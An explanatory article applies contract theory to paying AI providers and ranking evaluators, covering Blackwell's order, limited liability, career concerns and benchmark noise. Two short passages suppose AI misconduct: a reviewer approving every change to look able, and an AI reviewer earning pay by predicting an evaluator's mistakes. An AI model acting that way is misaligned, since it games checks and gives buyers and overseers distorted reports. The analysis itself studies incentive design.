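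Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2019) show in *The Informativeness Principle Without the First-Order Approach* that a signal that detects only small deviations can be worthless if the contract has to deter a large one. Suppose a buyer pays a provider to run a strong model and check its answers. The provider could skip the checks, which saves a little, or run a cheap model, which saves a lot. A log of the checks reveals whether the provider skipped them, but it doesn't reveal the cheap model if the provider still runs the checks. If a contract that deters using the cheap model also makes skipping the checks unprofitable, the buyer gains nothing from the log.

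They therefore require the signal to change the likelihood ratio between the wanted action and every alternative, which they call global informativeness. Even a signal that meets this condition may not help in special cases. In one of their examples, work either succeeds or fails and comes with a second signal of 0 or 1. Under the wanted action, all four combinations are equally likely. Two other actions take no effort and succeed less often, but successes come mostly with a 0 under the first and mostly with a 1 under the second. Paying more for a success with a 1 would help deter the first action but encourage the second by exactly as much, so the cheapest contract ignores the second signal.

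The balance has to be exact, so a slight change in the costs or probabilities breaks it. Chaigneau and colleagues prove that, outside a set of cases with measure zero, a globally informative signal has positive value whenever the principal does worse because effort is hidden. The principle therefore almost always holds for choices that have no natural order, such as which of several models to run. The gain may still be small, because a signal close to the exact balance would be worth very little.

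### When pay cannot fall any further

Limited liability can make strong evidence worthless. Suppose a buyer uses evaluator A and can also buy a report that grades the results more finely:

| Result | Good model | Cheap model | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent pass | 40% | 10% | 4 |
| Ordinary pass | 40% | 50% | 0.8 |
| Minor failure | 18% | 20% | 0.9 |
| Gross failure | 2% | 20% | 0.1 |

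As before, the good model costs an extra $1 per task and the provider is indifferent to risk, so a contract based only on passes and failures costs the buyer $4 per task on average. Adding a report that separates minor from gross failures does not lower that cost, because the provider already receives nothing for any failure and the buyer cannot pay less than that. This holds even though the report is highly informative, since the cheap model fails grossly ten times as often as the good one.

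A report that separates excellent from ordinary passes is very valuable to the buyer, who now pays only for an excellent pass. The bonus is $1/(0.4 − 0.1) = $3.33, and the expected payment falls to $1.33. A buyer dealing with a large provider at a posted price should therefore look for evidence that distinguishes among good results. By contrast, when the contractor is risk-averse and could be fined, a report that separates gross from minor failures is useful, because the term 1 − f_L/f_H in the pay condition is −9 for a gross failure and only about −0.11 for a minor one.

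Holmstrom's version of the condition allows for this. He limits payments to a range and finds that pay is at one end of it wherever no payment in the range satisfies the condition.

### When precision weakens the incentive

Making an existing signal more precise can also reduce effort if the contract pays only above a high threshold. *The Value of Informativeness for Contracting* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb, 2014) studies a risk-neutral agent whose payments cannot be negative and cannot rise faster than the signal. The best contract then resembles a stock option, paying nothing up to a threshold K and one dollar for each point above it.

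The incentive to work is the difference between what this contract is worth to an agent that works and to one that shirks. Suppose scores are normally distributed, with a mean of 1 under high effort and 0 under low effort. Expected pay can then be calculated for two thresholds and two levels of noise:

| Threshold K | Standard deviation | Pay with high effort | Pay with low effort | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
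| 0 | 1 | 1.083 | 0.399 | 0.684 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1.004 | 0.199 | 0.805 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.008 | 0.075 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.004 | 0.000 | 0.004 |

With a low threshold, noise mostly helps an agent that shirks, because a lucky score can earn it the payment and an unlucky one loses it nothing. A more precise signal therefore strengthens the incentive to work. If the threshold is so high that even a hard-working agent needs luck to reach it, more precision makes lucky scores rarer and weakens the incentive. A buyer that offers a bonus for exceptional benchmark scores could end up with less effort if it makes the benchmark more precise without changing the bonus.

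The buyer can fix this by lowering the threshold, K. With a standard deviation of 0.5, lowering K from 2 to about 1.33 restores the incentive of 0.075, and expected pay falls from 0.083 to just over 0.075. The better signal still saves the buyer money, but only a little, because the provider's rent was already small. In the 2014 paper by Chaigneau and colleagues, the gain from precision falls towards zero as the agency problem weakens.

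### Reputation as the incentive

A principal that can commit to a contract can always ignore an extra signal, so in the settings described so far the signal cannot make the principal worse off, apart from the cost of collecting it. The signal can do harm only if it changes something the contract does not govern, such as customers' opinion of a vendor.

Many vendors sell at a posted price with no payment for results, and their reason to do good work today is that customers will pay more tomorrow. Economists call this incentive career concerns. Bengt Holmström modelled it in a paper that circulated from 1982 and appeared in 1999. In the version set out by Rodina (2017), in *Information Design and Career Concerns*, customers see

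s = θ + e + ε

where θ is the vendor's ability, with variance σ_θ², and ε is noise with variance σ_ε². Customers later pay the vendor what they believe its ability to be. They subtract the effort they expect and attribute part of any remaining surprise to ability. That part is σ_θ²/(σ_θ² + σ_ε²), so one more unit of effort raises the vendor's later income by this fraction. If effort costs e²/2, the vendor chooses

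e = σ_θ²/(σ_θ² + σ_ε²)

Customers guess this effort correctly, so the vendor deceives nobody. The vendor still makes the effort because doing less than customers expect would make it look less able than it is.

The effect of more information on effort depends on what the information is about. If the variances of ability and noise are both 1, effort is 0.5. Cutting the noise variance to 0.25 raises effort to 0.8. If instead the noise variance stays at 1 and an independent body publishes a good test that cuts customers' uncertainty about ability from 1 to 0.25, effort falls to 0.25/1.25 = 0.2, because customers now have a firm view of the vendor's ability and one more good or bad job hardly changes it.

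This model fits a new vendor whose system customers cannot yet judge and whose everyday results become public. It fits less well if customers are also judging the vendor's honesty, such as whether it quietly switches to cheaper models, because a benchmark of its best model would not show that. The calculation also includes only effort. A published test of ability helps customers choose a vendor, and that benefit may be larger than the loss.

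More precise information about the work itself does not always help either. Rodina recounts that Mathias Dewatripont, Ian Jewitt and Jean Tirole used examples in 1999 to show that a more accurate measure of performance may fail to strengthen career concerns. Rodina identifies three conditions under which publishing every result is best: more effort makes good results more likely, good results indicate ability, and more effort makes results more revealing about ability. Whether the third condition holds depends on the task. On a hard proof, every system may fail without effort and only the able ones succeed with it, so effort reveals differences in ability. On routine data entry, every system may succeed with effort, so differences in ability show only when the systems make little effort.

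An example by Rodina shows what happens when the third condition fails. Low, medium and high effort produce a good result with probability 1/3, 1/2 and 2/3, at costs of 0, slightly over 1/6 and slightly over 1/2. A good result raises the vendor's later income by 2 if customers expect medium effort, but by only 1 if they expect low or high effort. With all results public, a vendor that customers expect to make medium effort does slightly better with high effort. Once customers expect high effort, the reward drops to 1 and the vendor prefers low effort, so low effort is the only stable outcome. Misreporting one good result in seven as bad would cut the reward for medium effort from 2 to 1.5 and make that effort stable. (Rodina's text misreports half of them, but on these numbers that would cut the reward to 2/3, which is too little.)

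### A buyer that cannot carry out its threat

Jacques Crémer, in *Arm's Length Relationships* (1995), considered a principal that cannot commit to punishing poor results. Suppose a client plans to replace its provider after a failed project. An able provider would be worth 10 to the client next year, a weak one 2, and a replacement 6 on average. After a failure, the client thinks there is a 40% chance that the provider is able, so keeping it would be worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 2 = 5.2 on average. This is less than the replacement's 6, so the client switches. The provider can foresee this, which gives it a reason to avoid failure.

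Now suppose the client can audit the provider after a failure and learn its true ability. The client keeps an able provider, because 10 is more than 6, so an able provider can neglect the project without losing the account. The audit improves the client's decision after a failure but makes failure more likely.

The argument holds only if ability lasts, effort is chosen afresh each time, and carrying out the threat depends on what the client wants after the event. A company that renews an AI contract every year and has full access to the provider's records may meet these conditions. The client can avoid the problem by writing automatic penalties into the contract, or by staying at arm's length and judging by results alone.

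### Agents that do what an able agent would be expected to do

Andrea Prat's *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (2005) distinguishes information about an agent's actions from information about their consequences. When the principal can observe the actions, an agent with a reputation to protect may ignore what it knows.

Suppose an AI system reviews software changes, 80% of which are sound. An able reviewer is always right, while a mediocre one is right 85% of the time. If both follow their own judgement, the able reviewer rejects 20% of changes and the mediocre one rejects 0.8 × 15% + 0.2 × 85% = 29%. A customer who sees only the decisions will therefore treat a rejection as a sign of mediocrity. The reviewer can protect its reputation by approving everything, even though a mediocre reviewer's rejections are correct 59% of the time. The customer then loses useful rejections and learns nothing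 about ability, because both kinds of reviewer approve every change.

The mechanism works only if the agent has information the observer lacks and cares about how able it looks. A vendor would resemble the example if customers could read its system's decisions in a log long before they learned which were right. If customers promptly learned whether every decision was right, including approvals, the reviewer in the example would do better to follow its evidence. Checking only the rejections would not be enough, because a wrong rejection would expose a mediocre reviewer but a wrong approval would go unnoticed.

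### Evaluations that teach the agent about its ability

Precise evaluation can also raise the cost of future incentives by teaching the agent how good it is. In Ostrizek (2022), in *Vague by Design*, a principal employs a risk-averse agent for two periods, and neither knows the agent's ability at the start. Effort raises the chance of good work by *b* if ability is low and by b + Δb if it is high. When both believe that ability is high with probability μ, the smallest bonus that induces effort, measured in utility, is

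c/(b + μ·Δb)

where c is the cost of effort. A pessimistic agent expects its effort to achieve little and needs a larger bonus. The bonus rises faster when beliefs fall than it drops when they rise, so learning raises the bonus on average.

Suppose c = 1, b = 0.2, Δb = 0.4 and μ = 0.5. An agent that has learned nothing needs a bonus of 2.5 in the second period. A hard-working agent does good work 40% of the time if its ability is low and 90% if it is high. After an accurate evaluation, an agent that did good work needs a bonus of about 2.1 and one that did bad work needs about 3.9. Good work occurs 65% of the time, so the average bonus is about 2.7.

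An accurate evaluation therefore makes effort cheaper to induce now but more expensive later. Ostrizek finds that the best first-period evaluation has two grades and is "tough", meaning that bad work never earns the bonus and good work may miss it. A poor grade is then less discouraging, because bad luck may explain it. If one in five pieces of good work received the poor grade, the average second-period bonus would fall to 2.6, but the first-period bonus would have to rise from 2.5 to 3.1. Noise weakens first-period incentives, sometimes so much that the best evaluation has none. In the final period, accurate evaluation is always best, because no later bonuses depend on what the agent learns.

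In Ostrizek's model, the principal does better to judge conduct than output, because the principal can then reward effort without revealing ability. In Prat's model, watching conduct causes the harm. The results differ because Prat's agent has private knowledge about the right decision, while Ostrizek's agent chooses only how hard to work.

Few AI vendors would resemble Ostrizek's agent, because the effect depends on the agent learning about its performance only through its grades and pay, and a vendor can usually test its own outputs. The closest case would be a small contractor that is judged on a client's confidential data and cannot tell from the work itself whether its system suits that client.

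## How can two evaluators be ranked by informativeness?

The informativeness principle compares a signal with the same signal plus an additional one. A buyer choosing among evaluators A, B and C cannot use it, because none of the three reports another's results along with its own. A passes 80% of the good model's work and 60% of the cheap model's, B passes 70% and 30%, and C passes 30% and 5%. The statistician David Blackwell published the classic method for comparing such signals in 1951 and 1953.

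### Blackwell's order

In Blackwell's order, one evaluator ranks above another if adding noise to the first one's results can reproduce the second one's. The noise, which statisticians call garbling, may depend on the result but not on what the agent did. For example, the buyer could run B and then change some verdicts at random, turning 5% of passes into failures and 45% of failures into passes. The good model's work would then pass 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.45 = 80% of the time, and the cheap model's work 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.45 = 60%. Those are A's pass rates, so B ranks above A.

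No such recipe turns B into C or C into B. To turn B into C, the buyer would have to pass 49% of the work that B passed and −14% of the work that B failed, which is impossible. The buyer cannot turn C into B either, because noise can only narrow the gap between the two pass rates, and C's gap is 25 points while B's is 40. The same kind of calculation shows that neither A nor C ranks above the other.

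The comparison is easier to see on a graph with the cheap model's pass rate on the horizontal axis and the good model's on the vertical axis, so that each evaluator is a point. Passing everything gives the top right corner, and passing nothing gives the bottom left. Randomising between the evaluator's verdict and one of these rules gives the straight line from the evaluator's point to that rule's corner. The two lines together form the evaluator's ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve. B's curve is above A's everywhere between the corners. C's curve starts above B's. When the cheap model passes 5% of the time, the good model passes 30% of the time under C and 12% under B. The curves cross where the cheap model passes about 16% of the time, and from there B's is higher. When the agent has two possible actions, one evaluator beats another in Blackwell's order exactly when its ROC curve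 is nowhere lower.

Blackwell proved that one evaluator ranks at least as high as another in this way exactly when everyone who bases a decision on the results does at least as well with it, whatever the decision. If two evaluators can't be ranked this way, each is better for some decisions.

The same argument applies to pay. Suppose the buyer has a contract that pays $5 for a pass on A. With B, the buyer could add the noise and pay $5 after 95% of passes and 45% of failures, which averages $4.75 for a pass and $2.25 for a failure. A risk-neutral provider would accept these averages in place of the random payments. The buyer can then subtract $2.25 from both without changing the incentive or making either payment negative. This leaves the $2.50 bonus needed with B, and the expected payment falls from $4 to $1.75. If the provider is risk-averse, replacing the random payments with certain ones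 would save money too.

Xia (2026), in *Comparisons of Experiments in Moral Hazard Problems*, credits Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart with showing in 1983 that an evaluator that ranks higher in Blackwell's order makes effort no more expensive to induce. The result requires that effort does not change the agent's attitude to risk. This condition holds for a risk-neutral provider and for one with exponential utility. It may fail for a small contractor that pays for computation in cash and becomes more cautious as its cash runs down. Frøystein Gjesdal had given an exception to the result in 1982, in which the principal has no information and both sides gain from making pay random. This can happen if a lottery hurts a shirking agent more than a working one.

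### Kim's criterion

Son Ku Kim proposed a different test in 1995, based on 1 − f_L/f_H, the ratio that determines a risk-averse agent's pay. The table gives this ratio for each verdict, with the verdict's probability under the good model in brackets.

| Evaluator | Pass | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 (80%) | −1.00 (20%) |
| B | 0.57 (70%) | −1.33 (30%) |
| C | 0.83 (30%) | −0.36 (70%) |

The ratio averages zero for every evaluator. Kim's criterion ranks one evaluator above another if its ratios are a mean-preserving spread of the other's, meaning they have the same average but lie further from it. B's ratios are a spread of A's, since a pass on B is stronger evidence for the good model and a failure is stronger evidence against it. C again cannot be ranked. Its passes are the strongest evidence for the good model of the three, but its failures are weak evidence against it because the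 good model also fails most of the time.

With only two actions, Kim's criterion ranks the same pairs as Blackwell's. When effort varies continuously, Kim's can rank more pairs because it depends only on small changes around the effort the principal wants. For example, an easy test may distinguish poor work from adequate work, while a hard test distinguishes adequate work from excellent work. Blackwell's criterion may not rank these two tests, but Kim's can rank the hard test higher if the principal wants excellent work.

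### Three orders for three kinds of contract

Holmström wrote in 1982 that nobody yet knew whether Blackwell's order was necessary for comparing signals in agency problems, or only sufficient. Xia finds that it is stricter than necessary, because it covers decision-makers who may choose among many actions after seeing a result, while a principal chooses only how much to pay.

Xia's model separates the outcome from the evaluator's report of it. The agent's action determines how likely each outcome, or state, is. The evaluator is a table of probabilities E, with a row for each state and a column for each verdict. If the contract gives the agent utility vⱼ after verdict j, its expected utility from pay in state i is

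uᵢ = Σⱼ Eᵢⱼ·vⱼ

An action that leads to state i with probability μ(i) and costs C is then worth Σ μ(i)·uᵢ − C to the agent. The evaluator and the contract affect the agent's choice only through the list of utilities u, so one evaluator is at least as good as another if it lets the principal produce every u that the other can. The set of possible u depends on which payments the principal may use.

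If payments are unrestricted, the set is the column space of E, and it determines which actions a contract can induce. Suppose a provider's code may be working and secure, working but insecure, or broken. Unit tests pass working code 90% of the time, whether or not it is secure, and broken code 10% of the time. Every contract based on these tests gives the provider the same expected utility for secure and insecure working code, so no bonus based on them can reward security. Adding a scanner that flags insecure code 55% of the time and secure code 45% of the time would make such a bonus possible, although the payments would have to be large.

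The column space order comes from research on paying people to report what they know. Azrieli, Chambers and colleagues (2023), in *Elicitability*, consider a drug company that has studied how often its drug works and a regulator that can run only a few trials of its own. With one patient, the regulator can pay the company to truthfully report the average success rate it expects. A payment of 1 − (μ − x)² does this, where μ is the company's report and x is 1 if the trial succeeds and 0 if it fails. With two patients, the regulator can also elicit the variance, but no finite number of trials is enough to elicit the median. Azrieli and colleagues find that noise in the regulator's data always makes it harder to learn from the data, but some noise doesn't reduce the regulator's ability to create incentives, though payments may need a wider range to make up for it.

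Limited liability restricts that range. If payments cannot be negative, the possible u form the conic span of E. Xia proves that, under limited liability and with a risk-neutral agent, one evaluator is at least as cheap as another in every problem if and only if the first's conic span contains the second's.

An example from Xia shows how this differs from Blackwell's order. A worker can raise the chance of the better of two outcomes, and the firm can choose among three measures, described here as judges. The first always gives a verdict and is right 70% of the time, so it has the same error rates as evaluator B. The second, the abstaining judge, gives no verdict half the time and is otherwise right 80% of the time. The third, the grading judge, always gives a verdict and marks it strong or weak equally often. Its strong verdicts are right 80% of the time and its weak ones 60%. To induce full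 effort, the firm must make the better outcome worth 2 more units of utility to the worker than the worse one.

| Judge | Expected payment, risk-neutral worker | Expected payment, worker with utility √(pay) |
|---|---|---|
| Always decides | 3.50 | 17.5 |
| Abstains half the time | 2.67 | 17.8 |
| Grades its verdicts | 2.67 | 15.5 |

A firm with a risk-neutral worker pays only for the verdict with the highest likelihood ratio. That ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4 for the abstaining judge and 0.7/0.3 = 2.33 for the judge that always decides. The abstaining judge is therefore cheaper for the firm, even though neither judge ranks above the other in Blackwell's order. Grading verdicts by strength does not help the firm, because it would never pay for a weak one.

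The conic span does not depend on how often the strongest verdict occurs, which matters when the worker is risk-averse. With square-root utility, the firm must pay about 44 with probability 0.4 under the abstaining judge and 25 with probability 0.7 under the judge that always decides, so the abstaining judge costs slightly more on average. The grading judge is now the cheapest, because the firm can pay about 34 for a strong favourable verdict and about 7 for a weak one. It is also more informative than both of the others in Blackwell's order, since ignoring its grades gives the judge that always decides and discarding its weak verdicts gives the abstaining judge.

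To cover risk aversion, Xia limits the utilities v to between 0 and 1, because very high pay may add almost no utility and severe punishments would drive the agent away. The possible u then form a shape called a zonotope. One evaluator's zonotope contains another's exactly when the first evaluator is at least as cheap in every problem where effort doesn't change attitudes to risk. With two states, the zonotope is the region between the ROC curve and the same curve turned upside down, so this is the ROC comparison again.

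The table lists the conditions under which evaluator E ranks at least as high as evaluator F. In three of the orders, F must equal E multiplied by some matrix G, and these orders differ in what G may contain.

| Order | Condition | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Column space | F = E·G for any G | E can induce every action that F can |
| Conic span | F = E·G, with no negative entries in G | E costs no more with a risk-neutral agent and limited liability |
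| Zonotope | Every sum of F's columns lies in E's zonotope | E costs no more in any problem where effort leaves attitudes to risk unchanged |
| Blackwell | F = E·G, with no negative entries in G and rows that sum to one | E is at least as useful for every decision |

Each condition in the table implies the ones above it, so an evaluator that ranks higher in Blackwell's order also ranks higher in the others. But an evaluator that can induce more actions may still be more expensive.

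For a pass-or-fail evaluator that carries any information, the conic span and zonotope orders are the same as Blackwell's. The rows of E and F both sum to one, since some verdict must occur. So if F = E·G, multiplying E by the row sums of G gives a column of ones, as does multiplying E by a column of ones. When no column of E is a combination of the others, these two multipliers must be equal, so every row of G sums to one and G is a garbling. The argument does not apply to the abstaining judge because its "no verdict" column is a combination of the other two. The zonotope order by itself coincides with Blackwell's whenever there are only two states, but with three or more it can rank pairs that Blackwell's order leaves unranked.

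Xia's results apply to scores with finitely many values. For continuous scores they need bounded likelihood ratios, which rule out Mirrlees's contract with its rare, enormous punishment. The guarantees must also hold for every possible problem, and Xia proves that no looser condition would work by constructing problems in which the agent can choose any probability distribution over the states at a smoothly rising cost. A provider with three models on its servers has far fewer options, so one evaluator may be cheaper for every task its client will set even though none of the orders ranks it first.

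### B or C?

B and C can both induce the provider to use the good model, and neither wins in any of the orders that concern cost. Yet a buyer with a particular contract in mind can still choose between them. With limited liability, a risk-neutral provider and an extra cost of $1 for the good model, the figures are:

| Evaluator | Bonus for a pass | Expected payment | Provider's rent |
|---|---|---|---|
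| A | $5.00 | $4.00 | $3.00 |
| B | $2.50 | $1.75 | $0.75 |
| C | $4.00 | $1.20 | $0.20 |

A buyer that wants the lowest average payment should choose C, the evaluator that fails the good model's work seven times in ten. The provider then receives $4 for three tasks in ten and nothing for the rest. The average payment is low because a provider that cheated would collect the bonus only one time in twenty. If the buyer cannot pay more than $3 for any one task, B is the better choice, because neither A nor C can then induce the provider to run the good model.

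B is also cheaper when the buyer wants to reward failures, as it would if it hired a red team to make an AI system go wrong. Say the team's effort costs $1 and lowers the system's pass rate from the good model's to the cheap model's. Paying for each failure then costs $1.75 on average with B and $3.80 with C, because under C the system fails 70% of the time even without the team's effort. Cases like this keep C from ranking above B in the conic span order, but they don't matter to a buyer that will only ever pay for good work.

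Running both evaluators gives a more informative signal, in Blackwell's order, than either one alone. If their errors are independent, the good model passes both 21% of the time and the cheap model 1.5%. Paying only for a double pass raises the bonus to $5.13 but lowers the expected payment to $1.08, so adding B to C is worth 12 cents per task.

### Ranking evaluators by a single number

Unlike any of these orders, a single number can rank every pair of evaluators, including pairs like B and C. Three common measures rank such pairs differently. A fourth evaluator, D, which passes 99% of the good model's work and 70% of the cheap model's, helps show how they differ.

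Under limited liability, the sensitivity p − q determines the bonus, and so the largest single payment, while the ratio q/p determines the expected payment. Fisher information, a standard statistical measure of how much a signal reveals about a small change in some quantity, is the squared sensitivity multiplied by the precision:

(p − q)²/(p(1 − p))

It is also the variance of the ratio in Kim's criterion. In Laffont and Martimort's formula for an agent that dislikes risk but accepts fines, the extra cost of hidden effort is inversely proportional to this variance. The last column of the table shows that cost when effort costs $1 and risk aversion r is 0.1 per dollar.

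| Evaluator | p − q | Bonus | q/p | Expected payment | Fisher information | Cost of risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | $5.00 | 0.75 | $4.00 | 0.25 | $0.200 |
| B | 0.40 | $2.50 | 0.43 | $1.75 | 0.76 | $0.066 |
| C | 0.25 | $4.00 | 0.17 | $1.20 | 0.30 | $0.168 |
| D | 0.29 | $3.45 | 0.71 | $3.41 | 8.49 | $0.006 |

Sensitivity ranks B first, the ratio q/p ranks C first, and Fisher information ranks D first by a wide margin. D is excellent when the contractor can pay fines. The buyer can offer $1.03 for a pass and charge $2.41 for a failure, and a contractor that runs the good model pays the fine on only one task in a hundred. When the contractor is a large provider that sells at a posted price and pays no fines, D costs the buyer almost as much as A.

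The accuracy figures that people usually quote for judges also rank pass-or-fail evaluators by p − q. On a test set with equal numbers of good and cheap outputs, an evaluator's accuracy is (p + 1 − q)/2, which is also the area under its ROC curve, another popular summary. A buyer that picks the most accurate judge can therefore offer the smallest bonus, but won't necessarily have the smallest bill.

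Fisher information also depends on the provider's level of effort. Suppose the provider runs the good model on a share x of tasks. The pass rate is then q + (p − q)·x, and the information about x uses the variance at that pass rate. If x is close to one, B gives 0.76 and C gives 0.30. If x is close to zero, B again gives 0.76, but C gives 1.32 because its passes are so rare that its variance is small. C is more informative than B about small changes in x as long as the provider uses the good model for less than about a fifth of its tasks.

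### Measuring the gap between two predictors

Blackwell's order also doesn't measure how much more informative the better evaluator is. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (Feng, Qian and Tang, 2025) measures this difference for predictors, which are systems that state the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. An AI judge that gives a 70% chance that some code is correct is one example. The informativeness gap of one predictor over another is the most that any user could gain by relying on the first instead of the second, when the outcome can change the payoff of any one action by at most 1. This limit only fixes the scale.

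Predictors are calibrated if events to which they give a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. For two calibrated predictors, the gap of the first over the second is

2·max over t of [S₁(t) − S₂(t)]

where S(t) is the average of max(t − prediction, 0). The gap is zero exactly when the second predictor is at least as good in Blackwell's order. Because the measure has a direction, a pair that Blackwell's order leaves unranked has a positive gap each way.

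The formula can be applied to the evaluators once the buyer has a starting belief about the provider. If the buyer starts with a 50% belief that the good model ran, a pass on B raises it to 70% and a failure lowers it to 30%. For C, the figures are 86% and 42%. B's gap over A is 0.129, and A's over B is zero. B's gap over C is 0.124, and C's over B is 0.055. The user who gains most from having B instead of C accepts work when the chance that the good model ran is above 42%. The user who gains most from having C instead of B has a threshold of 70%. B has the larger advantage by this measure, though C has the smaller expected payment. The gap applies to people who use a prediction to make a decision, so it should not guide a buyer who wants to induce effort with the smallest expected payment.

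Feng and colleagues extend the measure to predictors that are not calibrated, assuming that users take the stated probabilities at face value. Calibration alone does not make predictions useful, since a forecaster who says 50% every day is perfectly calibrated in a place where it rains on half of all days. Small differences in the stated numbers can also have large effects. Suppose one judge always says 50%, while another says 51% when the code is wrong and 49% when it is right. A user who accepts code above 50% would be wrong every time with the second judge, and the gap between the two judges is 0.5. Feng and colleagues use a case like this to prove that any measure that tracks the gap in both directions can change a lot when the predictions change only slightly.

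Estimating the gap requires only pairs of predictions and outcomes. The number of pairs needed grows with the inverse square of the error allowed, so halving the error takes four times as many. Feng and colleagues tested four language models that forecast weather and Bitcoin prices. In some cases, the usual measures disagreed or nearly tied while the gap favoured one model more clearly. Those measures were the Brier score, which is the average squared error of the probabilities, and expected calibration error, the average distance between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. They also tested six methods of adjusting a model's probabilities to improve calibration. Several widely used methods made the forecasts less useful for decisions in a substantial share of cases, even when they reduced calibration error. A developer who recalibrates an AI judge should therefore check that its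 scores have not become less useful for decisions.

### Paying for knowledge

Some AI agents are paid for a judgement, such as whether code is sound. Since the truth may take years to emerge, a buyer might check the agent's report against an evaluator's verdict. In *Expert Incentives under Partially Contractible States*, Xia (2025) studies contracts based on such checks for a risk-neutral expert with limited liability, who chooses what to investigate and how thoroughly. With two possible states and a pass-or-fail evaluator, the cheapest contract pays the expert only if its report and the evaluator's verdict agree.

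Two evaluators that Blackwell's order doesn't rank can still be ranked by how much it costs to pay an expert using each one. Xia compares an evaluator with B's error rates to one that passes 80% of sound code and 50% of faulty code, and their ROC curves cross. The second evaluator would be slightly cheaper for a red team that earns its pay from failures, at $1.67 against $1.75 for B. But B is cheaper for paying an expert, whatever the buyer wants the expert to learn and whatever the learning costs.

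An expert cannot change whether the code is sound, so a payment that depends on the state alone gives it no reason to investigate. The incentive comes entirely from the difference in pay between a right and a wrong report. A larger bonus for correctly reporting a fault also tempts the expert to report faults in sound code, so the buyer must also raise the bonus for correctly reporting sound code. The cost therefore depends on both verdicts. With B, each extra dollar of reward for correctly identifying faulty code gives the expert unearned pay of $0.225 when the code is faulty and $0.525 when it is sound. With the alternative, the amounts are $0.333 and $0.533. For correctly identifying sound code, the amounts are $0.525 and $0.225 with B, and $0.833 and $0.333 with the alternative.

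Xia's exact test uses differences between likelihood ratios. If p and q are the pass rates for sound and faulty code, it requires the better evaluator to have the larger value of both

(p − q)/(q(1 − q)) and (p − q)/(p(1 − p))

B scores 1.90 on both measures, and the alternative scores 1.20 and 1.88. The test still cannot rank B against C, which scores 5.26 and 1.19, assuming it passes sound code at the same rate as good work and faulty code at the same rate as cheap work. Rewarding an expert for recognising sound code costs less with C, while rewarding it for finding faults costs less with B.

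The ranking assumes that the expert's errors are independent of the evaluator's once the true state is fixed. An AI reviewer built on the same model as the evaluator would probably violate this assumption. It could earn the payment by predicting the evaluator's judgments, including the mistaken ones, while learning little about whether the code is sound.

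## How precise and how sensitive are the measures now used for AI agents?

The pass rates of evaluators A to D are invented, so a buyer would have to measure the pass rates of any real test or judge. A published benchmark score, such as 70% for a good model, corresponds to p, the pass rate when the agent makes the effort. Published scores don't include q, the pass rate when the agent takes a shortcut, which the buyer also needs.

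### Measuring an evaluator by varying effort

The buyer first picks the shortcut it most wants to deter, such as a cheaper model or a smaller token budget. It then runs one version of the agent with the shortcut and one without, keeping the prompts, tools and time limits the same. Both versions attempt the same n tasks, R times each. If the evaluator is a judge, it scores every output J times. The gap between the two average scores estimates the evaluator's sensitivity to that shortcut, and the repetitions show where the noise comes from:

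Var(gap) = (1/n)·[σ_task² + (2/R)·(σ_run² + σ_judge²/J)]

Here σ_task² is the variance across tasks in how much the shortcut matters, σ_run² is the variance between reruns of one version on the same task, and σ_judge² is the variance between a judge's scores for the same output. Adding tasks reduces all three sources of noise. Adding runs per task reduces the noise from reruns and the judge, while repeated judging reduces only the judge's noise. The buyer then divides the sensitivity by the standard deviation of the signal that will determine pay. If the contract pays for each task separately, that is the standard deviation of a single result, including the random variation from which task is drawn.

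The experiment has to be large enough to detect the gap. For a pass-or-fail evaluator with one run per task, the usual approximation for the number of tasks per version is

n = 7.85·[p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)]/(p − q)²

To have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap in a two-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate, evaluator A needs 79 tasks per version, B needs 21 and C needs 33. C had the lowest expected payment even though B needs fewer tasks, so the evaluator that detects a shortcut soonest is not always the cheapest one to base pay on.

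In an experiment much like this one, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026, *Identical Runs, Different Results*) had coding agents improve a program that predicts whether a flight will leave late. They scored the program on a million flights that no agent had seen, using AUC, the chance that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. Three agents each ran 52 times on a small model and 52 times on a larger model from the same family.

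The larger model raised the average score by 0.0091, which was 0.87 times the standard deviation between identical runs. Detecting a gap of that size takes about 21 runs per model, the same as for evaluator B. A buyer who ran each model once would find the smaller one ahead 28% of the time. The evaluator's scoring error was about 0.0005, roughly a twentieth of the standard deviation between runs, so nearly all the variation came from what the agents did.

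The same change of model was worth 0.0152 with an agent called pi and 0.0055 with one called OpenCode. By the same approximation, a buyer would need about 8 runs per model with pi and nearly 60 with OpenCode. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka scored the same programs on flights from the following year, the larger model's advantage fell from 0.87 to 0.44 standard deviations, which would quadruple the number of runs. A figure for sensitivity therefore applies to a particular agent and a particular set of data, and a buyer should measure it on work close to what it will pay for. (The experiment covered a single task, and the runs on the two models took place a day apart on hosted services that can change without notice.)

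### Noise from reruns and from the choice of tasks

Coding benchmarks show similar variation between runs. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three models ten times each, with two sets of tools and two temperature settings, on SWE-bench Verified, which uses unit tests to check repairs of 500 reported faults from open-source Python projects. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and the typical standard deviation was 1.5 points. With that much noise, detecting a two-point improvement takes about nine full runs of each agent, and detecting a one-point improvement takes 36.

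Setting the temperature to zero, which should make a model always choose its most likely next token, did not remove the variation. Small numerical differences in the computation still occasionally change a token, and the agent then follows a different path. In one case, two runs were identical for 93 tokens. One then searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the problem.

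*WatchPoint* (2026) compared a web-development agent with and without a simulated user who steps in only after a first attempt fails. The first attempts should have scored the same in both conditions, but on 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) they passed in one and failed in the other. On one task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, the same model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another, although the software started in the same state each time.

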